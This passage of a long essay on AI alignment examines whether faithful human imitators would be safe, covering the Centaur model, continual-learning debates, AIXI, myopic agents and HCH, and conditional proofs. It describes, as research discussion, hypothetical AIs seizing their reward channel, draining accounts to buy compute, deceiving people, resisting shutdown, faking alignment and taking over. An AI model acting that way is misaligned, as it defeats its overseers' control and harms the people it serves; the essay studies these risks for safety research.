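Psychologists have begun to study this difference with a model called Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They wanted a single model that could predict and simulate people's behaviour in any domain, so they trained a version of Llama 3.1 on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), each training example contained one participant's whole session. Centaur can therefore use a person's earlier choices to predict their later ones, which makes it more like a twin than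 the chatbots in the Turing test are.

Centaur predicts people's choices well, but Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that it often behaves unlike people when it makes a whole series of choices itself. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a participant makes 100 choices between two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after trial 50. She plays the first machine until she notices the swap, and changes to the second after trial 53. The prediction that she will repeat her previous choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after her first. A program that plays by this rule, repeating its last choice 98 times in 99, ignores the payouts. Its chance of changing machines in the ten trials after the swap is therefore only about one in ten, the same as in any other ten trials.

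Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task 32 times, with each run continuing from the model's own choices. On average, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it went back and forth almost at random. The original Llama, without the psychology training, predicted choices less accurately but adapted to the swap more convincingly. The data for this task came from a simple simulated learner rather than from people, so the comparison with people is less direct. Other experiments, however, have shown that people and animals switch within several trials.

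Their second task used the choices of 31 real participants. The experimenters dictated four choices, after which each participant had either one free choice or six. People with six choices are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted participants' choices about as well as a model designed for this kind of task. When Centaur chose for itself, the number of choices left did not affect it as it affects people. The third task, in which participants sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur predicted participants' choices in this task less well than a specialised model did. When it played, it often kept to an old rule after the change or abandoned a correct one, making both errors far more often than people do.

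These results fit the product formula for Joan's correspondence, which requires the right probabilities after every history. Centaur can score well on histories people produce and still be wrong about those its own choices create. A test that fed Joan's assistant her real correspondence one letter at a time would never reveal this fault.

Results are better for tasks without long sequences. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (September 2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can also hold for people. Participants compared options with several numerical features, while Centaur had been trained on a version with yes-or-no features. They received no feedback and each choice was independent of the last, so the errors that Namazova and colleagues found could not build up. The paper recommends going back to human participants for tasks further from what Centaur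 was trained on.

Critics have also questioned whether we can learn anything about thinking from Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and could in principle be fitted to data that have nothing to do with minds. This objection is weaker against a human imitator, which by definition only has to produce the right outputs. Namazova and colleagues make the same point about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But a correct mechanism would be one of the few reasons to expect correct behaviour in situations nobody has recorded, and Centaur's scores don't show that it has one.

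### Long jobs, rare events and real power

All these experiments are short. The fifteen-minute conversations contained a median of 22 messages, and Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting hours would better show what a model could do in a long deception. They also suggest using expert interrogators, or letting interrogators practise and paying them for correct answers. Doing Joan's work for a year would be harder still, since the assistant would have to remember what it promised in March and notice that a customer's story had changed.

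Small samples also provide little evidence about rare behaviour. GPT-4.5 with its persona played 254 games in the five-minute test, enough to judge its small talk but far too few to find out whether it would give a customer list to a rival.

No psychology experiment gives participants anything like total control over other people, either. Participants in these studies played for course credit or a small payment, and the worst result of a wrong answer was losing a game. The studies therefore can't be used to answer Barnett's objection to Cohen and Hutter.

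### Learning as Joan learns

Joan will also change. Over six months she might master a new billing system, and over twenty years she might become the best negotiator in the company. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation can capture Joan as she is today, and even Joan after a month of studying something familiar, but not the learning process that changes her.

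Byrnes asks the reader to imagine an imitator that watches a game-playing program learn the Atari game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps. The designers then freeze the imitator's parameters and ask it to continue. The original program improved by changing its own parameters as it played. The frozen imitator would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only the temporary calculations it makes while running. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, because it considers every possible program and would eventually find the right one. A real language model can only find the closest match among the things its own network can compute. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of steps of learning do is to carry them out.

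Byrnes's other example is a language model whose training data contain nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, but which is given textbooks on the subject to read while it works. He predicts that it could not solve problems that go beyond the books. Each idea in the subject depends on others, and the model has only a limited number of layers in which to make sense of them all before it produces its next word. A commenter replied that the model could write notes to itself, so that later steps could build on earlier conclusions. Byrnes answered that the notes would only be more text of the kind already in the textbooks, because a student can use her notes only once studying has changed her brain, and the same notes would not help her much if she sent them back to herself before she had started the subject.

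The commenter came to think a solution through notes was slightly less plausible, but still thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning this deep, since models already know the relevant fields. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so Byrnes's reasonably specific prediction remains a guess.

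Wyeth mostly agrees about frozen models, but he disagrees that this is a limit on imitation. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too, and he would let the imitator change its parameters as it runs. Training would still reward only resemblance to the person, including in how she learns. This matters for his plan because, as Byrnes says, if developers instead attach a separate learning system with some other goal, Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation no longer covers the result, for the same reason that it wouldn't cover the Pac-Man player.

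Byrnes proposed a test case in which AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, stops training at a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level. A second model is then trained on the complete record of how AlphaZero got there. Byrnes asked whether that model, with its parameters frozen, could extend the pattern to a rating of 3500. Wyeth said it certainly could not. Byrnes then asked why a future imitator should be able to extend the progress of human science if it could not do the same for chess. Wyeth said he had taken the first question to be about present methods. He thought a future imitator could do both, but that in chess it would probably have to play about as many games as AlphaZero. His position is consistent, but it means the imitator has to do the learning itself, at its owners' expense.

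Branwen, who wrote the story about the imitator and the superintelligent machine, proposed a more concrete scheme for Go. A language model writes out a position with an estimate of how good each move is, looks a few moves ahead, corrects the estimates and then trains on the corrections. Byrnes had no particular objection, because the model's parameters change as it plays and he had only wanted to establish that something has to change them.

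The two sides came closest when Byrnes described a procedure that he thought could work in principle. Designers would write down a family of learning methods that includes the human one, then use Joan's behaviour to find the member that matches her. Wyeth accepted this as one way of putting his idea. They still disagree about where the family would come from. Byrnes expects that building anything that learns like a human will require reverse-engineering the brain. He points out that searching through learning methods takes so much computation that developers normally do it only to tune a few settings. Wyeth sees no reason in principle why imitation could not find or improve such a method. He would bet, weakly, that modest changes to present systems, such as occasionally retraining a model on its own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning.

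*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method somewhat like this. One model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a task together with an expert's demonstration, and the student sees only the task. The student makes an attempt, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's, so that the model can later do the task without the demonstration. This gives Wyeth some support, since the parameters change without anyone specifying a reward. But the teacher can pass on only what the model can already learn from a demonstration it is shown, and Byrnes doubts that it could learn a whole new field that way. The method also copies what the expert did without copying how she became an expert.

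Byrnes seems right about the systems that exist, and Wyeth's proposal is coherent but needs a learning method that nobody has. It would also be hard to check how closely the resulting system imitated a person. An exact imitator would learn as Joan does, because it would match her after every history, including those in which she has learned something. An approximate one might match her for months while learning slightly different things from her mail, and its conclusions would affect what it learned the following year.

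### Whether safe motives have to be human

If machines resemble people only in part, the question is how much resemblance safety requires. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that much of the resemblance is missing. According to Carlsmith, they expect present methods to produce AIs driven by a mix of strange motives that happened to earn high rewards in training. The world such an AI most wanted would contain almost nothing that people value, and a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world. Carlsmith sees this as a version of an older argument that even a small flaw in an AI's values is fatal because the AI pursues those values so hard.

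Carlsmith grants much of this for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals with unlimited power, but developers don't have to build one. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, and for that the most important motives are those that make an AI turn down opportunities to go rogue. Those motives apply to actions rather than to the long-term future, and they can be peculiar as long as they work on the dangerous inputs the AI actually meets. An assistant might refuse to send out the customer list for reasons Joan would find bizarre, and the list would be just as safe. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would fool no human, yet can be reliable enough for ordinary use, even on pictures unlike those in their training data.

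Carlsmith also doubts that present models are as alien as the argument supposes. They learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness from human text early in training, whereas evolution could not make our ancestors aim at reproductive success itself because they had no concept of it. Simple training methods have produced fairly well-behaved assistants whose good behaviour carries over, imperfectly, to new situations. Models sometimes deceive people or resist being shut down, but Carlsmith thinks that in the cases so far they have mostly been trying to finish a task, pursuing some other goal that people can recognise, or slipping from one human-like character into another. He argues that people who treat such incidents as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many times nothing went wrong.

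The last point is logically right, but some occasions provide stronger evidence than others. A million polite replies to ordinary letters are weak evidence about an AI that could take control of its own reward. Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and that his argument doesn't rule out an AI that fakes good behaviour during training. He offers the photocopier company a narrower goal. Its assistant would only need to refuse the few replies that would do serious harm, rather than match Joan's probabilities for every possible reply, and a company can build and test for those refusals without first producing a faithful copy of her. For AIs much more capable than people, he still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives to make them refuse power, and he would want to stop doing so as soon as possible.

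## What a result about an unbuilt system can establish

Nobody has a faithful copy of Joan, so the photocopier company might ask what it gains from a proof that such a copy would be as safe as she is. One answer is that it gains nothing, because the proof assumes the copy exists, and making the copy is the hard part. In an old fable, some mice agree that a bell round the cat's neck would warn them when it came near, but none of them knows how to put it there. *Cat-Belling Problems*, an essay by Yudkowsky named after the fable, explains why he looks bored when people describe their clever schemes for aligning superintelligent AI. The opposite answer is that the company gains a definite goal, a system whose replies have the same probabilities as Joan's, in place of a vague one, an AI that acts in our interests.

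People can disagree about this while accepting the same conditional. In the comments on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, the critic who compared Mijic's test to hiring bank tellers suggested restating the whole post as an implication: if you can build a machine that makes human imitators, the technical side of alignment becomes mostly trivial. Mijic did not object to this wording, but the two disagreed about how hard it would be to build the machine.

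Whether a conditional is empty depends on what it assumes. Suppose a consultant tells the company that if it had an assistant that always gave customers the right answer, no customer would have grounds for complaint. That is true, but the company still has to find the right answers, which was its original problem. If the consultant says instead that an exact copy of Joan would lose the customer list no more often than Joan does, the company at least knows whose behaviour to study.

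### Chess on an unlimited computer

In *Unbounded analysis*, an article for Arbital, Yudkowsky defends research on programs that nobody could run. An *unbounded solution* is a program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. His main example is Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a machine could play perfect chess. The machine would follow every possible game to its end, then work backwards to find the moves that led to the best result. The search would eventually finish, because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But there are roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no real computer could do it.

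Shannon then described a weaker player that looks only a limited number of moves ahead and judges the positions it reaches, for example by counting the pieces on each side. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. Programmers had needed both faster computers and new ideas such as *alpha-beta pruning*, which lets a program abandon a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than another it has already found.

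Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. He was writing about the Mechanical Turk, which was presented as a chess-playing automaton, and he correctly concluded that it had a man inside. He reasoned that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he thought, no move necessarily follows from any other, and play also depends on what the opponent chooses to do. He believed one could prove mathematically that a mind was operating the Turk. His argument is entirely wrong, but Yudkowsky finds it amazingly sophisticated for its time because it identifies what makes chess hard to compute, the huge number of possible moves.

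Poe had neither a fast enough machine nor any idea what a chess-playing machine would have to do. Shannon knew what it would have to do, mainly because Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had since worked out what computation is. Yudkowsky concludes that someone with an unbounded solution may still be decades from a practical one, but someone without even an unbounded solution is confused about the problem. A speaker in his Arbital dialogue *Solomonoff induction* complains that people overreact to the 47 years, as if the delay made Shannon's understanding worthless.

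Readers questioned the comparison when the dialogue reappeared on LessWrong as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021). Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that considers every possible program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. One commenter pointed out that Shannon refuted Poe with something people could build. A machine of wheels and gears that looked two moves ahead would play badly, but it would beat some beginners. Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation, and the commenter argued that even a version limited to programs of moderate length would be too much for a computer made of all the matter in the observable universe. The commenter listed several stages between having no idea and having a practical program: a method that needs infinite computation, then one that needs a finite but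 absurd amount, then one that needs a computer the size of the universe, then one that needs a computer some thousands of times better than ours. Each stage may take as much new understanding as the one before, so finding a method that needs infinite computation could be a small part of the work.

Another commenter noted that an unbounded solution can look nothing like the practical one. A list can be sorted by trying every possible order until one is right. For twenty names, that could mean trying 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, while comparing each name with every other takes only 190 comparisons. Someone replied that the wasteful method is still a huge step up from not understanding what sorting is. This seems right, because the wasteful method includes a test for success, which is to read through the list once and check that it is in order.

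A human imitator needs information about the person it imitates as well as computing power, unlike a program for chess or sorting. Shannon's chess procedure lacked only computing power, because the rules of chess determine who wins from every position. But suppose a customer asks Joan whether to keep paying rent to a bankrupt company. Even an unlimited computer that had read all her mail would find many policies that fit it equally well, and would have no way to check which policy's reply was the one Joan would write.

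### Where the hard part can hide

Yudkowsky describes two ways in which an unbounded analysis can fail to clarify a problem. One is to use an undefined term for the part that nobody understands. He imagines a philosopher of chess who says that the ideal program should evaluate the ideal goodness of each move, and who gives that goodness a Greek letter so that the paper looks formal. A programmer can write the code that reads the opponent's moves and draws the board, with random numbers as a placeholder for goodness. But she can't write the code that computes goodness, because the philosopher never gave her an *effective specification*, meaning a description precise enough to turn into a program, even one that would need too much computing power to run.

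Yudkowsky points out that she discovered this when she failed to write the module, before she had a program to run. With practice, she could have discovered it sooner by failing to outline the module on a whiteboard. He therefore tests philosophical reasoning about AI by asking whether anyone could write the code yet, given unlimited computing power but no oracle that supplies the missing quantity.

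*AIXI* is his example of a specification that passes. Marcus Hutter, later a co-author of the imitation theorem, designed it as an ideal agent that seeks reward. It considers every program p that could have produced its experience so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then follows the plan π for which

∑ 2^(−length of p) × (total reward that π earns if p is the true environment)

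is largest, and repeats the calculation after each new observation. Nobody can run this, but every term in it has a definite meaning. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, nobody could answer that they hadn't meant that. An AIXI that answered the photocopier company's mail, with the number of closed complaints as its reward, would alter the counter if it found a way. Yudkowsky calls the proposal a watershed for alignment theory because people could, for the first time, point to a completely specified agent and show that it was misaligned. A specification can therefore be very useful even if the system it describes would be a disaster.

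AIXI also shows how an undefined term can return to a formula. The formula assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it. A real machine can damage its own hardware, and Yudkowsky says that nobody has a solution for an agent that can do this, even with unlimited computing power. If somebody added a term for "the expected value of all effects on the agent itself" without saying how to calculate it, the formula would look complete but would no longer describe a program.

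The other failure is to simplify the problem until the hard part is gone. Yudkowsky's example concerns agents that rewrite themselves and want their successors to keep the same goals. One could assume that the agent simulates each possible successor exactly to see what it would do. The agent would then have to be larger than its successors, but the interesting successors are at least as capable as the agent. He says a common sign of this mistake is that the paper was too easy to write. The remedy is to turn the objection into a new requirement and try again. In this case, the agent must be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. Researchers who added this requirement could not find a satisfactory solution even when they allowed an unlimited search for proofs, which suggested that they had kept at least some of the hard part.

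The simplest argument for imitation is open to the same charge. It assumes that a system has exactly Joan's probabilities after every history, which removes the unfamiliar letters, hidden optimisers and accumulating errors that an engineer would face. Still, "whatever Joan would do" is not quite an undefined term, because the company can hand Joan a letter and see what she writes, whereas nobody can look up the ideal goodness of a chess move.

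### What cryptographers get from an unproved assumption

Conditional proofs are routine in cryptography. In 1979, Michael Rabin described a code whose public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To send a number x, you square it, divide the result by N and transmit the remainder. Rabin proved that anyone who can reliably decode such messages can also factorise N. Nobody has proved that factorising large numbers is hard, so the code's security depends on the assumption that it is.

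The proof is short enough to try with N = 77. Suppose you secretly pick 9. Its square is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. You then ask the supposed code-breaker for a number below 77 whose square leaves the same remainder. The possible answers are 2, 9, 68 and 75. The code-breaker can't know which one you started with, so half the time the answer will be 2 or 75. If it is 2, the difference between 9 and 2 is 7, which is one of the secret primes. If it is 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. The chance that twenty attempts all fail to reveal the primes is about one in a million.

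This conditional is useful because of its assumption. Factorising is a precisely defined task, and anyone can check a claimed answer by multiplying. Mathematicians have worked on the problem for centuries, more recently with money and state secrets at stake. Many different systems rely on the difficulty of factorising or of closely related problems, so when someone makes progress against one system, users of the others know that theirs may be at risk too. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factorise quickly. Cryptographers knew from the proofs and known attacks which codes they would have to replace, and could start designing new ones before anyone had built such a computer.

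The assumption that somebody can build a faithful imitator of Joan does much less well. It isn't precise until someone says how faithful the imitator must be and in which situations. One can attack a particular candidate by finding a letter that it answers differently from Joan, but nobody can check the letters she will never answer. Repeated failure to build an imitator counts against the proposal, which needs the task to be possible, whereas every failed attempt to factorise a large number makes the cryptographers' assumption a little more believable, because they need the task to be impossible in practice. The company can also use Rabin's code without knowing whether its assumption holds, but it can't use a faithful copy of Joan until somebody has built one.

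Cryptography also shows that a proof covers only what its definitions cover. If an attacker can persuade the owner of the key to decode messages the attacker has chosen, the attacker can use the owner as the code-breaker in the calculation above and recover the primes. Rabin's theorem remains true, but it protects only against people who have to break the code without the owner's help. An imitation theorem about everyday correspondence would have the same weakness if a rival firm designed letters to confuse the assistant.

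### A safe target and an unsafe imitator

An exchange from November 2021 shows how much the wording of a conditional's "if" clause can matter. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) sketches how developers might use existing machine-learning methods to align AI. Its author, Evan Hubinger, expected the details to be wrong. He argued that if people can write a plausible plan with no fundamental obstacle, then a solution is hard to carry out, but people know how to begin.

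Hubinger's first step was to describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything we want from powerful AI but never have a reason to deceive. His best candidate was a *myopic* agent, which cares only about its next action and not about what follows from it. Yudkowsky answered that this step was the hard part. He compared it to putting the bell on the cat, and the other steps to discussing what to do once the cat was wearing it. This surprised Hubinger, who had expected the first step to be one of the easier ones.

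Another participant, Edouard Harris, tried to restate the disagreement using the example of a trustworthy man called Bob. If developers could run Bob's brain a million times faster, they could give him a million years of thinking time before anyone else built dangerous AI. Since they can't copy his brain, they would train a model on his behaviour instead. Yudkowsky said his objection was that the copying would fail, not, as Harris had thought, that nobody can find a Bob who deserves so much trust. He thought a copy good enough to do the work of an army of Bobs would arrive many years after the world had ended, and imperfect copies that did that much work would kill everybody.

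Hubinger agreed with this as an objection to plain imitation. A model that looked like Bob and came with no other guarantee would not be safe to amplify, and perhaps not even to train. But he separated three things that are easy to confuse:

- the result of actually amplifying Bob, for example by letting the real man consult perfect copies of himself
- a model that behaves like Bob or his amplified self on the training data
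- a model that really has the aim of doing what amplified Bob would do.

Hubinger thought actual amplification was very likely to be both safe and superhuman, though he called it a purely theoretical construct and doubted that it could fully compete with other AI. He did not think it was therefore safe to give a machine the aim of imitating amplified Bob. Suppose the company tells a powerful system to predict the answers of a billion copies of Joan as accurately as possible. The prediction takes an enormous amount of computing, so the system might empty the company's bank account to buy more computers. It would do this to make its predictions more accurate, even though no copy of Joan would have suggested it.

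As a remedy, Hubinger proposed an agent whose aim concerns only the action it outputs, not the state of the world. It would prefer the right answer to the wrong one, but it would not value having better computers for finding the answer. He cited Alex Turner's proof that the incentive to gain resources, which many different goals share, disappears when an agent's aim concerns its own history of observations and actions. He added that this wasn't quite enough, because the agent might still, for example, change itself into another kind of agent or create others that did care about the world.

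Hubinger cited a decision rule called LCDT as evidence that all these problems have a solution. An LCDT agent assumes that its actions cannot influence any other agent. Joe Collman objected that an imitator of HCH has to simulate people, and that an LCDT agent would reason horribly about the people it simulates because it would assume that nothing it did could affect them. He accepted that the rule removed the bad incentives, but expected the agent to be too broken to be useful. If he is right, LCDT shows that an agent can lack those incentives, but not that such an agent could be useful.

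Several people suspected that Hubinger had only moved the danger. John Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to say that the long-term planning was now inside HCH, which would turn out to be either dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough. A commenter arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf compared the plan to adding gears to a perpetual-motion machine. The commenter argued that a model that copies the original completely will also copy any deception, while one that copies less will probably lose the planning ability that made the original useful. Hubinger replied that developers should imitate something that doesn't deceive. He said they couldn't run it directly instead, because everything both safe and competitive to imitate, such as HCH, takes too much computation to run.

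His reply answers the dilemma if there is an honest and sufficiently capable original to imitate. Hubinger himself suspected that HCH was too weak for the most demanding tasks, and suggested replacing it with more powerful aims that a myopic agent could still pursue safely. That would make the plan more capable but lose the reassurance that comes from imitating people.

Richard Ngo asked why it should be easier to make a system aim to imitate HCH than to make it aim to do what people want. A system trained to imitate HCH has to plan for the long term in order to predict it, and might end up with HCH's long-term goals instead of the goal of imitating it. Hubinger answered that people already know how to build weak myopic agents, but don't know how to build an agent that obeys humans at any level of ability. This is some reason to prefer his target, but it may not apply to a system capable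 of imitating a billion people, which is very different from a weak program that picks the best next action.

Wentworth also set two conditions on the argument that imitated researchers would be at least as likely as real ones to solve alignment. The AI must imitate them correctly, and it must do the kind of research they would actually do. HCH does not meet the second condition, and he expected it to do considerably worse than ordinary research in both safety and capability.

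### A good conditional with an unlikely antecedent

Let A be the antecedent, that somebody builds a sufficiently faithful imitator in time for it to matter. The chance that things go well is

P(well) = P(A) × P(well | A) + P(not A) × P(well | not A)

Suppose a proof convinces everyone that things would go well with probability 95% if A were true, but A has only a 2% chance of being true. The case where A is true then contributes 1.9% to the overall chance that things go well. If things have a 10% chance of going well without an imitator, the other case contributes 9.8%, for a total of 11.7%. A better proof that raised the 95% to 100% would add 0.1 percentage points to that total, while raising the chance of A from 2% to 10% would add 6.8.

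These invented figures show why a person can accept a conditional and still not find it reassuring, and why strengthening its condition doesn't help. Suppose researchers weaken A to require only an imitator that errs on one letter in a thousand. They might give the weaker condition a 30% chance of being met and think that it leads to safety only 20% of the time. That route contributes a 6% chance of safety, more than three times as much as the route with the better proof.

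A conditional can be more valuable as a guide to what to build. Suppose a laboratory can raise the chance of only one of two antecedents from 2% to 10%, and that things would go well with probability 95% under one and 50% under the other. Choosing the better one adds 3.6 percentage points more to the chance that things go well than choosing the other would. The laboratory would need the conditional results to know which one is better. This is the best reply to people who dismiss such results because the system doesn't exist, since the decision whether to build a system has to be made before it exists.

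Conditional results can also show that two desirable properties are compatible. If a superhuman group of imitated researchers would be safe, then superhuman ability and safety do not exclude each other, and any general argument that they do must contain a mistake. This reasoning works only if such a group is possible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove any claim about an exact copy of Joan that answers the same letters better than she does. Joan herself shows that her behaviour is possible for ordinary letters at ordinary speed. Nothing similar shows that a billion copies of her could work together productively, and the superhuman ability is supposed to come from that collaboration.

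A result about an unbuilt system can also help locate the difficulty, as the exchange under Hubinger's post shows. Harris first thought it lay in Bob's character, Yudkowsky in the quality and timing of the copies, and Hubinger in giving the imitator the right kind of aim. They did not reach agreement, but each could say which part of the "if" he doubted, which would have been harder with a plan to "make the AI care about us".

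Finally, every conditional can be turned round. If a faithful imitator of Joan would be as safe as Joan, then an assistant that is more dangerous than Joan is not a faithful imitator. For one incident, the inference is only probable. Suppose Joan has a one-in-a-million chance of giving away the customer list in a given year, and an unfaithful assistant has one chance in a hundred. The company is 99% sure that its assistant is faithful, and then the list goes out. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant is faithful falls to

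(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

The company now knows to look for a fault in the copying rather than in Joan's character, but it learns this only after losing the list. The inference is also weaker if nobody has established how trustworthy Joan is, because the assistant might have copied her perfectly.

### Four tests

The failures and successes above suggest four questions to ask of a conditional result:

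1. Does the antecedent have an effective specification?
2. Is it easier to achieve than the original goal?
3. Is an approximation good enough?
4. Does the result suggest what to do next?

The philosopher's theory of chess fails the first question, while Shannon's procedure passes it. The mice forgot to ask the second. Shannon's weaker player passes the third and fourth, because it still plays decent chess by looking a few moves ahead and it showed programmers what to improve. The answers are quite different for the emulation argument, HCH, Mijic's proof and the 2022 theorem on the imitator that asks for help.

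**Specification.** With an unlimited computer, a programmer could write a simulation of Joan's brain cells and leave a blank for the data from a scan. This is less troubling than leaving "ideal goodness" undefined, because the missing data are measurements of a physical object, although nobody knows how detailed they must be. HCH needs only a few more lines of code, which make the program call itself whenever Joan consults a copy of herself. It has the same blank, but small experiments can use real people instead of the simulation.

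Mijic compared his criterion to a building's centre of mass, but a centre of mass can be calculated from quantities we can measure. For boxes of 10 and 30 kilograms placed four metres apart, the centre of mass is three metres from the lighter box. Mijic's criterion requires a comparison with many versions of Joan's year, which nobody can obtain. The 2022 theorem does best on this point because it comes with a complete algorithm. A company with an unlimited computer, a suitable list of policies and access to Joan could run the algorithm, though the company would have to guess how small to set the threshold for plausible policies.

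Emulation replaces a problem about values with problems in microscopy and neuroscience, where researchers can at least measure progress, though they might not finish in time. MIRI chose to focus on AI written as new software partly because it seemed difficult to achieve brain emulation before somebody worked out the brain's algorithms and put them in a program. HCH is harder still if it depends on imitations or emulations, since it also needs a way for the copies to work together. Mijic's proof requires copies of everyone with any control over the world, but it does not require any of them to be especially good.

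Yudkowsky's complaint about timing applies to all of these. When Harris suggested that copying Bob was much harder than the easiest way to build a general AI, so somebody else would build one years earlier, Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view. The complaint applies only partly to the 2022 theorem, which shows how to get safe behaviour from an uncertain learner and a helpful demonstrator without assuming that a faithful imitator already exists. But the theorem assumes far more computation than any real machine can do, and a rival who doesn't insist on the guarantee need not wait for a version that needs less.

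The usual alternative has also changed since 2021. Yudkowsky mostly drafted *Cat-Belling Problems* that year and published it in 2026 with a note remarking that people used to invent clever plans of their own, and now say they will ask Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to solve the problem. The imitation argument does not support this plan just because language models learned from human text. Wentworth's comparison with human researchers applies to a correct imitation of them, and developers have trained current models to do more than imitate.

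**Approximation.** People remain recognisably themselves after a bad night's sleep, which is some evidence that an emulation could tolerate small random errors, but little evidence that it could tolerate a systematic error in the scan. Errors can also build up in HCH and in Mijic's replacement argument, and neither includes a figure for how accurate the copies must be.

For the 2022 theorem, one can work out part of the answer. Suppose that Joan's exact policy isn't on the imitator's list, but that some policy on it never gives an action more than c times the probability that Joan would. While that policy remains plausible, the inequality for a single reply, in which θ is the probability of asking her, becomes

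P(a) ≤ (c + θ) × P(a if Joan were writing)

With c = 2, an action that Joan would take once in a million replies has a probability of at most three in a million. An approximation that is off by a factor of two would therefore still give very good protection for each reply, but only if it stayed among the plausible policies. Cohen and colleagues guarantee that only for Joan's exact policy.

Yudkowsky's more general reason to study ideal systems is that more capable machines may resemble them more closely. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, but to a human observer, modern ones just seem to play good moves. Imitators could lose their quirks in the same way on familiar mail, where better prediction brings their replies closer to Joan's. This is much less clear for letters she never answered, because nothing in the training data corrects the remaining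 quirks.

The emulation argument suggests two next steps, collecting better recordings of brains and finding out how much detail a simulation needs. HCH led to experiments on whether people can divide up a problem. The results were disappointing, but they are useful because they concern an assumption the proposal depends on. Mijic's proof has led to less, because his suggestions for building the copies would make sense without it.

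The 2022 theorem leaves the much smaller problem of approximating the lowest plausible probability with a feasible amount of computing while keeping a good description of the demonstrator on the list. Researchers can already test ways of doing this with a few networks and a demonstrator whose policy they know. They could leave that policy off the list, give the learner years of ordinary letters, and see whether it asks for help when the bankruptcy letter arrives.

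## Analogies with physics and computing

Scientists have learned a great deal from imagining things nobody could build, such as Newton's cannon that fires a ball around the Earth, or a computer with unlimited memory. In debates about alignment, defenders of ideal systems compare their work to Newton's. Critics compare it to designs for perpetual-motion machines, on which inventors wasted years. The strength of either comparison depends on what the ideal system has in common with the thing it is compared to.

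### When a resemblance supports a conclusion

The simplest argument by analogy is that two things resemble each other, so something true of one is also true of the other. The philosopher of science John Norton notes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that such arguments have often failed. Parts of the moon look like seas, but they hold no water. Heat flows from hotter places to colder ones like a fluid, so scientists concluded that it was an indestructible substance, which they called caloric. Sound needs air and water waves need water, so physicists supposed that light needed a medium too.

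In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse described a more careful method. She listed the known similarities between two things (the *positive analogy*) and the known differences (the *negative analogy*), then asked how they bear on whether the second thing has a feature that nobody has yet observed in it. One of her examples was whether there are people on the moon, given that there are people on the Earth. The moon is round like the Earth but has no air, and the difference matters much more because people need air to live, while roundness has little to do with survival.

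By this method, the photocopier company has only a weak argument for trusting a language model with Joan's mailbox. The model and Joan both write polite letters and explain leases correctly. The open question is whether the model would also refuse to give a rival the customer list. Joan refuses because she would lose her job and because she has known some of the customers for years. The model has no job to lose, and its politeness has little to do with whether it would refuse.

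Norton notes that Hesse gives no general rule for weighing similarities against differences. Later philosophers proposed more elaborate rules, but the important steps in applying them still required judgement. Norton concludes that no general rule exists, and that each analogy needs its own *fact of analogy*, something true of both cases that justifies the inference.

His example is Galileo, who saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grow and join it. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the valleys do, so Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains, some of them four miles high. This conclusion is supported by the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. The other similarities between the Earth and the moon are irrelevant. Galileo could have compared the moon to a head turning in lantern light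 instead, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

The analogy between Joan and a perfect imitator of her rests on the fact that its replies have the same probabilities as hers after every history. This shows that the imitator would lose the customer list as rarely as she would in the same position. It does not show that a thousand copies would work well together, because Joan has never worked with copies of herself. For a real assistant trained on her mail, the company has evidence that the probabilities match only for ordinary letters.

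### Perpetual motion

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky describes a man he calls Mr L, who announced on a mailing list in about 1996 a drive that would push a spaceship without throwing anything out. Small masses would run around the inside of a cylinder. The drive would speed them up at the top and slow them down at the bottom, so that they moved faster on the right side than on the left. Mr L thought the faster masses would press harder on the wall and push the ship to the right.

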